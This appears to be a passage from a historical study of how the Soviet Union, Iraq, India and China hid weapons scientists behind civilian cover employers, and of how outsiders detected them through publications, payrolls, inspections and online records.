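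Even a carefully edited paper reveals its subject. Neither bacterium lives in the wild in Russia, and the diseases rarely appeared in the Soviet Union. Unlike the rest of the anti-plague system, the Volgograd institute had no local outbreaks to study and no field stations. A foreign reader could reasonably have asked why a Soviet public health institute studied melioidosis so much. But these bacteria can infect people through the air and no vaccine existed, so a country that feared a germ attack would also have studied them. The cover story of defensive research therefore explained the choice of subject too.

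Domaradskij's career shows how ordinary a weapons scientist could look. According to the biographical entry *Domaradskij, Igor V. 1925-*, he ran anti-plague institutes in Irkutsk and Rostov-on-Don before 1973, then worked for the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, in Moscow and Obolensk, until 1992. A colleague abroad would have seen a plague expert move from public health into industry in his late forties, an ordinary career move. In Powell's *Return to Obolensk*, an excerpt from a book on plague, Wendy Orent, who helped him write his memoir, remarks that he admits to making plague into a weapon in the memoir but not in his monograph.

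The anti-plague institutes make a useful comparison because most of their work was what it seemed to be. Their scientists published some of it, and Zilinskas finds papers that could easily have counted as defence against germ warfare, though no Soviet publication labelled them that way. He calls this ironic, since the treaty allowed defensive work. But the label would have shown readers which institutes worked on Problem 5, the cover story for Ferment.

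Meanwhile, the military drew on the anti-plague system's work. Anti-plague researchers had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the defence ministry. Military analysts monitored every project at the anti-plague institutes and asked the health ministry for anything they wanted. Two former anti-plague scientists tell of a colleague in Rostov who was using genetic engineering on the plague bacterium until KGB men broke into his office safe and took all his handwritten notes. The story comes from a humorous reminiscence, so its details may be exaggerated.

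### Why Western analysts could not be sure

In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military compound. American officials suspected an accident with biological weapons, and the Carter and Reagan administrations sent half a dozen or more formal protests. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. This was plausible because anthrax was a familiar disease of Soviet livestock, and 3,500 farm animals had died of it in 1960 even after a huge vaccination campaign. The Americans were right, but the accident happened at an army plant and gave them little information about Biopreparat's civilian institutes.

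Otherwise the West knew little. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, quotes their judgment that American intelligence in 1970–1979 was "meager and often of dubious value" and only a little better in the 1980s. The Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union of making weapons from fungal toxins, a charge that later research has not supported and that made correct accusations easier to doubt.

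Good microbiology papers were likely to appear whether or not there was a weapons programme, so a sound paper on plague immunity was almost no evidence either way. The number of papers per scientist would have been a better clue. In a hypothetical civilian institute, 400 scientists each publish one paper every two years, for a total of 200 papers a year. A cover institute of the same size that spent 15% of its effort on civilian work would publish about 30. A foreign reader who saw only the journals would take it for a genuine civilian institute with 60 scientists. To notice the shortfall, the reader would need to know how many scientists worked there, and then rule out ordinary explanations such as heavy production duties or poor management.

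The German lecture lists Peierls used had a similar limit, as they could not rule out a project that left professors in their posts. Biopreparat was even harder to detect because it recruited people openly into new jobs and had a civilian reason for hiring them.

Soviet officials had the same trouble judging American work, though their suspicion was false. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a small delegation around its former laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research centre. He complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials who distrusted Nixon's decision argued that the Americans had closed the military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, which is roughly what the Soviet Union itself was doing. Innocent papers from American universities could not have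 disproved this claim, however many there were.

Until mid-1971 the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision, since no available Central Committee document mentions it and none of the officials he interviewed thought it had mattered. He adds that Soviet intelligence apparently never located the supposed programme.

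### Pasechnik leaves

In 1975 Pasechnik, then 38, received an offer to lead the new Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, his home city. It began serious work only in 1980, after he had fought for staff, equipment and buildings. Officially it developed vaccines and new ways of protecting crops, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Pasechnik told Urban that nobody ever explained the institute's real purpose to him directly, and that he worked it out from the top-secret documents he received as director. He said he learned only after he left that the work broke a treaty.

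Because the institute was in the middle of a city, it used harmless vaccine strains instead of dangerous ones. This was mainly for safety, but it also meant that the bacteria it kept matched its official story. From 1983 to 1985 the staff worked on tularaemia, a disease that people can catch from rabbits, and used an explosive chamber and aerosol rooms to test how well the germs spread. In 1984 Biopreparat's council ordered intensive work on plague, whose virulent strains stayed at Obolensk.

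Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989. Zilinskas in one place gives the date as March, but October has better support, since both Leitenberg and the historian David Hoffman give it and Soviet officials were preparing for awkward questions by December. Zilinskas writes that Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris, while Urban says he was on a business trip to Britain, but in both accounts he was abroad. A closed town in its early years would not have let a man like him take a holiday, but the director of a civilian institute could plausibly travel on business, so the cover that made him look ordinary to foreigners also gave him a chance to defect.

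He could tell the British how the institutes and the army divided the work, which nobody could have learned from the institutes' publications. Leningrad worked on making germs more effective, Obolensk supplied plague and anthrax, Koltsovo worked on viruses, and the army tested the results in the Aral Sea. As a director, he had access to documents that an ordinary Biopreparat scientist never saw, but he knew less about military planning.

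Papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, are better evidence of the government's reaction than memoirs. The National Security Archive published them in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). A memorandum of 19 December 1989 records a decision to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk accident on natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and saying that the accident was under investigation. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording the next day, and two officials complained that he had no right to disclose anything about biological weapons.

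On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. (Leitenberg puts it in mid-March, but the Soviet notes of the meeting support May.) The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, sent Gorbachev a very selective history of the programme. Hoffman thinks it is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before the letter. Leitenberg is certain he knew the programme was illegal, and notes that the Politburo had been discussing it since November 1986. Both agree that the denials continued. In August Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

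The official reply to the protest came from Biopreparat and the arms industry's commission, and Alibek took it to the foreign ministry. According to Alibek, Karpov said he knew who Alibek was and that nothing in the reply was true. Alibek is the only source for this conversation, but the January papers show that Karpov had good reason to doubt the reply.

British and American experts visited some of the institutes in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. The cover story had lasted for years while outsiders could only read about the institutes, but it was much less convincing to specialists who already had Pasechnik's account and could walk around the buildings and ask what each room was for.

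### Alibek and the limits of the evidence

President Yeltsin admitted the programme in early 1992 and banned it that April. His foreign ministry then gave the United Nations a declaration that named Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo among the sites of the work. In December Urban took a television crew to Pasechnik's old institute, where his successor, Yevgeny Sventitsky, said the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Urban replied that officials in Moscow had already confirmed its involvement, but the managers did not change their story. Another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe Sventitsky. According to Pasechnik, Sventitsky had once been in charge of the explosive chamber.

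Alibek reached the United States later that year. Pasechnik had seen the programme from one institute, while Alibek had worked at headquarters and could describe its plans and production. He said the last five-year plan had listed nearly 300 projects, and the country had been ready to make enough dry anthrax for a large missile's ten warheads within two weeks. In *Biohazard* he describes a 1988 meeting about arming the SS-18, the biggest Soviet nuclear missile, with germs. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. Alibek may have been right that the meeting took place but wrong about how far the plan got.

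Historians depend mostly on people who served in Biopreparat for accounts of how the cover worked inside the institutes. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists, and Russian law makes it a crime to reveal details of the old programme. People who left the country or wrote memoirs may differ from those who stayed quiet, and managers may overestimate how much their subordinates believed the official story. The Katayev papers confirm the deception at the top of the government, but they do not show what new technicians at Obolensk were told.

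Much less is known about the defence ministry's institutes than about the civilian ones with their elaborate cover stories. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the ministry had spoken truthfully about its part, and its three main biological laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014. Those laboratories had ordinary military secrecy and no civilian business to keep up.

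## 1981–2003: Iraq's nuclear staff under civilian employers

Iraq, unlike Biopreparat in its early years, had to hide its weapons work from visiting inspectors. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but a few states promise not to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that promise, visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. In the 1980s Iraq worked secretly on enrichment at the same centre, and for most of that time the staff involved had the same official employer as the centre's other staff.

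### One commission, two programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq could not buy a replacement and turned to enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 until the material can fuel a weapon. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the enrichment work, told inspectors it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack, according to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), which draws on Iraqi documents, interviews and Albright's own part in the later inspections. Four months after the raid, Jaffar reportedly convinced Saddam Hussein that Iraq could stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without serious difficulty (Federation of American Scientists, *Deception Activities*).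 Staying in helped hide the staff, since a country with a declared research centre has an ordinary reason to employ nuclear physicists.

In January 1982 the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, which ran Tuwaitha, set up an Office of Studies and Development to work on enrichment. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), which searched for banned weapons after the American-led invasion of 2003, traced the office's history. According to *Nuclear*, a volume of ISG's 2004 report, the office had no more than several hundred staff, most of them from the commission. A commission physicist who joined the office kept the same employer and could keep the same workplace, so foreign colleagues would not have seen anyone leave. The office's name changed several times afterwards.

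| Date | Magnetic enrichment and, later, weapon design | Gaseous diffusion and, later, centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | Office of Studies and Development, atomic energy commission | Same office |
| Late 1982 | Office 3000, atomic energy commission | Same office |
| August 1987 | Office 3000 | Engineering Design Directorate, under Hussein Kamel |
| May 1988 | Office 3000 | Engineering Design Center, industry ministry |
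| November 1988 | Office 3000, industry ministry | Engineering Design Center |
| January 1989 | Petrochemical Project 3, industry ministry | Engineering Design Center |

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ran the new Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization. Much of its work was on conventional arms, which gave it a reason for guards and secrecy unrelated to nuclear weapons. The nuclear programme's name, Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3), suited a country with a large petrochemical industry, and FAS thinks this helped to hide the programme's purchases abroad.

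In August 1987 the diffusion group left Tuwaitha for Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and began to develop centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas. Albright collected several explanations for the move, none of which was secrecy. Inspectors mostly attributed it to a clash between Jaffar and the group's leader, Mahdi Ubeidy. Khidhir Hamza, a senior nuclear scientist who left Iraq in 1994, said Ubeidy had boasted to Kamel that he could separate uranium in the laboratory, then failed and blamed Jaffar for not supporting him.

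Rashdiya became one of the programme's best-hidden sites. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft bombed nearly all of Iraq's key nuclear facilities, but the coalition did not find or attack Rashdiya. Iraq then used the group's history to keep the site hidden. Later that year it admitted to centrifuge research but described it as a small effort at Tuwaitha, where Ubeidy's group had worked until 1987. They could describe the old laboratories from memory, and the bombing had left inspectors with few buildings there to check.

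### What the inspectors could see

Before 1991 the IAEA's inspectors at Tuwaitha saw two research reactors, a small laboratory that made reactor fuel, and a storage area. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) puts these areas at not much more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors were there to check that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still present and still in peaceful use. They could do this without a list of staff, by measuring the fuel and comparing the results with the records.

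The inspectors had little scope to go further. Kelley (2023), a former inspector in Iraq, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency did not normally look for undeclared material and facilities at the time. In theory it could demand a special inspection, but it has hardly ever done so, because pressing a sovereign state this way could cause a serious crisis. FAS adds that tension among the agency's members after the Israeli raid made it harder to press Iraq in particular.

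Jaffar's staff began enriching uranium in Building 80 at Tuwaitha in the spring of 1988, using electromagnetic separators that worked on the same principle as the wartime plant in Tennessee. An inspector who met one of the operators would have learned nothing about whether Iraq had a secret programme, because a physicist is just as likely to turn up at a nuclear research centre without one (a likelihood ratio of about one).

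A complete staff list could have been more useful, because Iraq would have had to explain what several hundred people did at a centre whose declared work was mainly running two small reactors. Iraq could have said they were researching isotopes or materials, but the IAEA could then have asked to see that research.

Western intelligence services knew more than the inspectors did. They had followed the centrifuge programme for years through its purchases in Europe, according to Kelley, and European newspapers often wrote about it. The United States also knew, as the IAEA did not, that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing uranium concentrate. Placing staff under civilian employers could not have prevented either discovery, because both concerned equipment and materials. It was better at hiding where people worked and how large the programme had become.

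### Students, conferences and cover stories

The programme also needed knowledge that Iraq lacked, so its staff and agents went abroad to get it. O'Neill (2001), in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, reports a series of interviews with Hamza, who had headed weapon design for part of his career. Hamza said that the Iraqis compiled lists of useful reports from the IAEA's database of nuclear literature and a leading index of scientific journals. They avoided ordering the reports directly because such a large order might have looked suspicious given Iraq's small civilian programme. "If you acquire information through the IAEA, you might get asked questions," he said.

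Iraqi intelligence used networks of students to photocopy the reports in university libraries, and front companies in Europe bought others and sent them on. Students are unlikely to stand out doing this, since they normally photocopy technical papers.

Conferences were another ordinary reason for the staff to travel. In 1989 members of Kamel's ministry attended one in Portland, Oregon, where they collected the latest material on explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the core of an implosion bomb evenly. They also met people who could supply fast electronics. According to Hamza, the Iraqis learned from the papers there which direction to take.

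Hamza listed devising credible cover stories as one reason to gather information. His visit to an American national laboratory helped Iraq construct a cover story for buying an accelerator, which it wanted for its electromagnetic programme. Accelerators and electromagnetic separators both use magnets to steer beams of charged particles, so an accelerator project is a believable reason to want some of the same technology. A convincing buyer has to know what a real accelerator project would order and what a supplier might ask. The visit probably taught Hamza some of this, though O'Neill does not say exactly how it helped.

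Training courses could serve the same purpose. In the second half of 1989 about 20 Iraqis attended courses, for between four days and ten weeks each, at INTERATOM, a German company that built the piping systems linking centrifuges for Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. They studied vacuum technology, welding, piping design and the properties of maraging steel, a very strong steel used in aircraft and missiles as well as centrifuges. INTERATOM did not know why they wanted the training. The Iraqis later told inspectors that some of them had also slipped into classified areas and copied the dimensions and layout of pipes and valves. The company cancelled more courses planned for 1990 because the West German government had grown suspicious.

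Hamza is a better witness to the 1980s than to later years. He said work on gaseous diffusion continued and made progress in the 1990s, but ISG concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. He also gave O'Neill no concrete example of having obtained classified American documents, although he thought contact with people who had access to them could be useful. His account of students and libraries describes work he took part in or could have observed, and it fits what other Iraqis told Albright about INTERATOM.

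### Two raids in Baghdad

After the war, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 and the ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq, read any document and question anyone, rights they had never had at Tuwaitha. Iraq at first denied having any material that could be used in nuclear weapons. At the end of May, Kamel ordered his staff to collect all documents and equipment that revealed violations of the treaty, and to leave at least one set of the documents with a senior scientist. Managers told researchers to get rid of their laboratories, some of which reappeared in universities and institutes. In July, after inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying off the separators' magnets, Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium, but still did not admit to designing a bomb.

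In the sixth inspection, from 22 to 30 September (IAEA 1991), the team looked for evidence of the design work. American intelligence had identified two office buildings in central Baghdad. About 90% of the inspectors were American, and many were Arabic linguists, because the team had to decide quickly which of thousands of pages to take. The raids began before dawn, and Kelley describes them as dangerous. At the first building, Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors keep the documents they had collected.

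The next day the team searched the other building, which Thorne identifies as the headquarters of PC-3, and took more documents. The inspectors refused to give them up, so Iraqi officials would not let them leave the car park. Television crews broadcast the confrontation around the world, and Iraq eventually let the team go with the documents.

Accounts differ slightly on how long the stand-off lasted. A caption in IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* gives three days. Thorne gives "three days and nights" in his text, but the timeline printed with his article dates the stand-off from 24 to 28 September, a span of four nights and three whole days. "Three days" is therefore right if it leaves out the part-days at either end, but three nights is too few. The best estimate is about four days. If the team occupied the car park on the 24th, it had entered the first building on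 the 23rd.

The most important find was a pair of progress reports in Arabic, which the inspectors quickly smuggled out of the country. According to Thorne, one of them showed that Iraqi scientists had been developing a polonium-beryllium initiator, which releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. They had also done calculations for a simple implosion bomb and begun work on detonators and firing systems. On 14 October Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on building a weapon.

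The documents also identified staff. Thorne lists organisation charts and payrolls among them, and says that they showed a large, well-organised and well-funded programme. In a letter to the President of the Security Council on 24 September, Iraq (1991) objected that the inspectors had exceeded their mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical personnel. Both sides, despite their opposing interests, reported that the team had found personnel records. It is less clear which records came from which building, and so how many of the originals left Iraq. Iraq's description of the staff as "industrial and metallurgical" matched their cover, since on paper they worked for an industry ministry.

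### Why a payroll defeats a cover employer

A cover employer works because each outsider sees only a small part of an employee's life. A neighbour hears that a man works in petrochemicals, while an IAEA inspector sees a physicist at a research centre. But the secret organisation has to pay each person the right salary and record who reports to whom, so its files combine the facts that outsiders see separately.

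A cover name on the payroll hides very little, because the staff's specialties can still reveal the work. A hundred chemical engineers would look normal at a petrochemical project, but a hundred nuclear physicists, magnet designers and explosives specialists would raise suspicion. Soviet box numbers had the same weakness, since a list of everyone paid by one box would have made its work fairly clear.

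The list also removes the problem of base rates, because an inspector who has it doesn't have to pick the recruits out from everyone who stopped publishing. The inspector can ask to see the people on the list and check what each of them used to publish.

Even part of a payroll can indicate the size of the whole staff. In an invented example, inspectors recover payroll pages with 600 names and a set of secret technical reports by 300 authors, and 120 people appear in both.

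- Share of the authors who are on the recovered pages: 120 out of 300, or 40%.
- Estimated staff, if the pages cover 40% of everyone: 600 ÷ 0.4, or 1,500.

The estimate depends on the recovered pages listing the same share of authors as of other staff. If the pages came mainly from the research offices, they would list a smaller share of the technicians and drivers, and the true total would be higher than the estimate.

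A payroll is good evidence only if nobody has altered it for inspectors. Thorne attributes the find in Baghdad to a security lapse, which suggests that the officials did not expect outsiders to read these files. When they had time to prepare, they made records harder to use. Inspectors referred to buildings by numbers from American maps, and Iraqi officials adopted those numbers in their answers. Documents with Iraq's own numbers turned up later, but the officials refused to explain how the two systems matched, and the inspectors often couldn't work it out. A file that gave a team's building number might therefore not show where the team had worked.

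When UN officials went to question Kamel after his defection to Jordan in 1995, they took a contract interpreter. Kelley recounts that Kamel told them to get the man out of the room, saying "He works for me!" If that was true, Kamel's organisation could have learned what other Iraqis had told inspectors through him.

### How many people there were

The best-known early estimate, repeated by FAS, is that PC-3 employed over 20,000 people, including 7,000 scientists and engineers, and cost $7 to $10 billion over a decade. In 1993 the CIA told Congress that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. Albright thought there were probably only a few hundred key people. ISG wrote in 2004 that the whole programme had "several thousand personnel" when it ended in early 1991.

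The estimates differ partly because they count different people. FAS's 7,000 are scientists and engineers, while the CIA's 7,000 also include technicians, which implies fewer scientists. ISG's several thousand could be the same group. If the 20,000 figure is right, it must include many others, perhaps builders and workers at supplying factories. FAS also applies its totals to PC-3, a name that Iraq adopted only in January 1989 and that did not cover the centrifuge team.

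The programme's technical reports provide a rough check. The National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), a statement from the office that dealt with the inspectors, counts 1,572 reports by Office 3000 and PC-3, or about 175 a year over the nine years from January 1982. If each report had one author, 7,000 scientists would each have written one every 40 years, and 700 would each have written one every four years. Many engineers make drawings and equipment instead of writing reports, and the count leaves out the centrifuge team's reports. Still, the figure suggests that hundreds of people, or at most the low thousands, were doing research.

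Albright's account of the enrichment plants is another reason to doubt that Iraq had 7,000 nuclear scientists, since a country with that many should have had less trouble staffing them. Iraq planned to equip two plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, at about the same time, but it could not train staff for both at once, and Tarmiya was already short of trained people.

Watching for physicists who stop publishing can detect only the few hundred with a scientific reputation, but a search for payrolls, housing or careless talk can draw on several thousand people.

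### Where the scientists went after 1991

ISG concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 but wanted to keep its experts. It quotes him as wanting to keep nuclear scientists together so that they would be "available when needed". From about 1992 the government moved many of them to related jobs in the Military Industrial Commission, the state arms organisation, where the work helped them keep up their weapons knowledge. Others remained with the atomic energy commission. The government barred scientists from leaving their jobs or the country. In the late 1990s it gave staff in both organisations large pay rises and put new money into university research.

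Iraq told inspectors that many of the old teams had stayed together, working in what one inspector called "unreal career fields". Iraq said the work was permitted, but inspectors suspected that it was keeping the teams in reserve to restart the nuclear programme. They had good reason, because Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme in much the same way. According to FAS, it kept that programme's core technical groups together at the Al Hakam site and denied until 1995 that the programme had ever existed.

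A team that stays together is poor evidence of active weapons work, however. A state that is building a bomb would keep its specialists together, and so would one that has stopped but wants to be able to start again. Suppose the chance of keeping them together is 95% in both cases, and 20% for a state that has given up weapons for good. An inspector who finds the team intact should then think it much less likely that the state has given up for good. But the finding does not change the odds of an active programme versus a dormant one, which was the main question in Iraq from 1998.

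Until they left in December 1998, the inspectors could follow what Iraq's nuclear scientists were doing. They interviewed the key scientists regularly, and Kelley counts about 1,500 visits and interviews between 1994 and 1998, mostly at machine-tool factories, chemical plants and other non-nuclear sites. After the inspectors left, outsiders still knew that Iraq had the people but could no longer see what they were doing. In 2002 Albright wrote that the absence of inspectors raised deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress towards a weapon. The inspectors returned late that year and found that Iraq had restarted nothing significant. According to Kelley, much of the information that governments gave them consisted of ten-year-old suspicions.

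ISG reached the same conclusion after the invasion. It found that some projects employing former weapons scientists could have been useful to a new programme, including a rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, and a copper vapour laser, but it found no sign that Iraq intended them for that purpose. The scientists' expertise had decayed since 1991, even though the government had stopped them from leaving.

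The secrecy also damaged the scientists' careers. They had published nothing from this work, and the IAEA had taken every copy of the technical reports that might have replaced publications. Iraq complained in 1997 that the scientists who wrote the reports could not win promotion because nobody could assess their work. Iraq was campaigning for an end to sanctions and had a motive to stress such hardships, but the complaint is plausible. Breit's committee, by contrast, had kept the dates of American physicists' withheld papers so that they could claim credit later.

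## 1998–2026: Hiding scientists when records can be searched

India had fewer people to deceive than Iraq when it tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no inspector could ask to see its weapons work. It had also exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and foreign governments knew who led its programme. It still had to hide that a test was coming, because foreign pressure might have stopped it. In 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations at the Pokhran test site, and Washington had pressed India to call them off.

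### India's scientists in uniform

Outlook India's *Omerta Code* cites newspaper reports that some of the scientists flew to other cities under assumed names before going on to Pokhran. V. K. Saraswat, who directed a missile project in Hyderabad, told colleagues he was going to Delhi for a holiday, though the temperature there was about 40 degrees.

At the site the scientists posed as army engineers of the 58th Regiment, with false identity cards and badly fitting uniforms, according to The Quint. Abdul Kalam, the defence minister's scientific adviser, became Major General Prithviraj. R. Chidambaram, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, became Colonel Natraj. TwoCircles' *Games bomb makers played to keep the tests a top secret* reports that they were slow to answer to these names. When K. Santhanam, who coordinated the weapons work, addressed Kalam by his false name, Kalam stared at him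 blankly, and Chidambaram looked the other way when he heard "Natraj". Most of these stories come from popular articles written years later, so the details may be embellished.

The uniforms were meant to avoid drawing the attention of villagers, who were used to seeing soldiers on an army range. The teams used false names and code words in case the CIA was listening to their communications, according to DailyO. To avoid being seen by satellites, they worked at night, when they thought detection unlikely, and swept the sand around new holes to match the wind's direction. The Quint reports that they moved the equipment in four army trucks instead of a long convoy.

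Hiding the site work probably contributed far more to secrecy than hiding the people. A photograph of fresh digging at the shafts would have warned the Americans no matter who was there. Hiding the people guarded against a smaller risk, that somebody would report the country's leading bomb scientists arriving in the desert, and it is not clear that anyone was watching for them. Chidambaram's trips to Delhi were often conspicuous, because aides at Bombay airport got him onto the plane without a security check. Among Indians, secrecy about the date mattered more. Chand (2020), a retired general who took part, recalls in *SHAKTI 98* that even the army's corps commander did not know the timing until the second week of May.

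The cover also had to last only until the tests. Frontline's *Technological, scientific success* (1998) reported that Kalam and Chidambaram held a joint press conference in Delhi under their own names on 17 May. False names used for only a few weeks leave little for anyone to check, whereas the Soviet atomic towns had to keep theirs consistent for four decades.

The American review of the failure, led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah, focused mostly on the habits of American intelligence. Tenet (1998), in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence*, conceded on behalf of the CIA, "We did not get it right. Period." Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, reported the argument that analysts should have watched much more closely for signs of a test once India had a government committed to "inducting" nuclear weapons. He described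 a persistent tendency to discount moves by other countries that seem irrational. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* finds the official explanations for missing the 1974 and 1998 tests "strikingly similar", which suggests a lasting American weakness more than a new Indian technique. India's secrecy also contributed, but disguising scientists as colonels was a small part of it.

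### A cover that has to match old data

The Library of Congress analysts who identified Korolev in 1964 compared one essay with conference programmes, book catalogues and old newspapers by hand. Since the 1990s publishers, universities and patent offices have put much of this material online. Searching for an author's name in Scopus, a commercial index of research papers, returns their papers, their co-authors and the institution on each paper. A thesis lists a supervisor, a patent usually lists an inventor and an owner, and a staff page may add a photograph. These records also existed on paper, but an analyst had to know which library to visit.

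An institute can delete its own web pages, but web archives keep dated copies of many sites, and its scientists' papers remain in databases outside the state's control. Deletion can even help an analyst, who can compare last year's staff list with this year's to find the missing names. Most of those people will have left for ordinary reasons. But suppose 5% of an institute's staff leave each year. A laboratory of 15 people would then lose fewer than one person a year on average. If all 15 disappear from the list in a month, ordinary turnover cannot explain it, although a merger or a redesigned website could.

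A scientist's false employer now has to be consistent with years of data that many people entered for different purposes. Suppose an author or editor mistakenly gives the real employer on one record in a hundred.

- For a scientist with 30 records, the chance of at least one slip is about 26%.
- For 50 such scientists who share a cover employer, at least one slip is practically certain.

A single slip can expose everyone else who used the same name, because a search for that name brings up all their papers.

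### Institutes that exist on paper

The best-documented case concerns scientists of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Picking flowers, making honey* (Joske, 2018), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007. Most were open about where they came from, but Joske found two dozen new cases of scientists who were not, at least 17 of whom had gone to Australia.

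| Name given to foreigners | Military employer behind it | What the name was | Where it turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology | Rocket Force Engineering University | Apparently exists only on paper | At least five visiting scholars |
| Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute | PLA Information Engineering University | Apparently exists only on paper | More than 1,300 papers |
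| Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping | PLA Information Engineering University | A military institute absorbed in 1999 | Nearly 300 papers |
| Changsha Institute of Technology | National University of Defense Technology | A military institute absorbed in 1975 | Apparently no longer in use |
| Luoyang University | PLA Foreign Languages Institute | A real civilian university nearby | A New Zealand residency application |

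These names hid the scientists' military employer from visa officers and host universities, but not the scientists themselves or their absence from home. In 2002 a Chinese agency for overseas study told a customer that many military colleges had civilian-sounding names for outside use, and that using one was the best way to avoid being refused a visa. The agency was not an official source, but its answer suggests the practice was hardly a secret in China.

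The covers failed because some journals printed both the employer meant for Chinese readers and the one meant for foreign readers. Joske found a paper in a Chinese-language journal that listed its first author at the PLA Information Engineering University in Chinese and at the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute in English. Joske then sampled other authors who had used the institute's name and could show that nearly all of them worked at the military university. The Soviet plants had also used different names for different correspondents, but those correspondents, such as railway clerks and pension offices, never received the same document.

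The researchers probably left the true name in the Chinese text because their colleagues and promotion boards read it, and a scientist who published under an institute that did not exist might get no credit at home. This is an inference, since nobody has published the PLA's instructions to its authors. At some conferences, some researchers from the Information Engineering University used the cover name while others gave the university's real name, which made the match easier to find.

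Joske's two dozen cases are about 1% of the scientists sent abroad, but the true share may be larger. Around half of those sent were doctoral students, whom a search of published papers can usually identify. The rest were visiting scholars on trips of up to a year, and few left traces online. Major General Hu Changhua, a leading missile expert, spent four months at a German university in 2008 and published nothing there.

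Some of the names may have an innocent explanation. Scientists may keep using an institute's old name after a merger, and the surveying institute had a real history. But habit cannot explain an institute that appears to exist only in its authors' papers.

### An expulsion from Norway

A scientist's cover may be hard to prove in court even when other researchers can see through it. In January 2015 Norway expelled Hu Xiaoxiang, a Chinese scientist at the University of Agder, and his supervisor because the authorities thought Hu's research could help develop hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Hu had written five papers on hypersonic vehicles with the supervisor, and all five listed the Xi'an institute as Hu's employer. A Norwegian grant for offshore wind energy research had supported the work.

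Joske later linked Hu to the Rocket Force Engineering University through its website, which reported that he had won an award for his doctoral thesis on hypersonic aircraft. A paper Hu published soon after the expulsion listed his affiliation as the missile university in its Chinese abstract and as the Xi'an institute in its English one.

In September 2015 a court overturned the expulsions. Hu's lawyer said there was no evidence that Hu had collaborated with China on missile research, and the university welcomed the ruling as a victory for academic freedom. The government later won its appeal against the supervisor, but the outcome for Hu is unclear. Neither the ruling on the supervisor nor the press coverage mentioned the Xi'an institute. Joske thinks the Norwegian authorities probably had classified information they could not discuss, so a search of public records three years later may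 have produced a better argument than the state felt able to make.

Few of the scientists have replied to such findings. Yang Jian, who had taught at the military language institute in Luoyang and later became a New Zealand member of parliament, told reporters that "the system asked me to use the partner university". When O'Keeffe and Korn (2018) reported Joske's findings in an American newspaper, neither the Chinese embassy in Washington nor the scholars they named responded. The State Department told them that visa applicants who hide facts relevant to national security risk removal. The University of New South Wales, which had published more papers with PLA scientists than any other university in the five English-speaking intelligence allies, had already called fears for its security and intellectual property entirely unfounded.

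The think tank has since put its research into a public database of Chinese universities, so a host can check an applicant's employer without repeating the work. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) describes new profiles of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes, and data on partnerships with state-owned arms companies. Such a list helps only with organisations that somebody has already identified, so a new cover institute would pass as civilian until somebody found a mistake that exposed it. The same limit applies to the count by the House Select Committee on the CCP, an American congressional body, of over 700 papers written with partners in China's defence research base.

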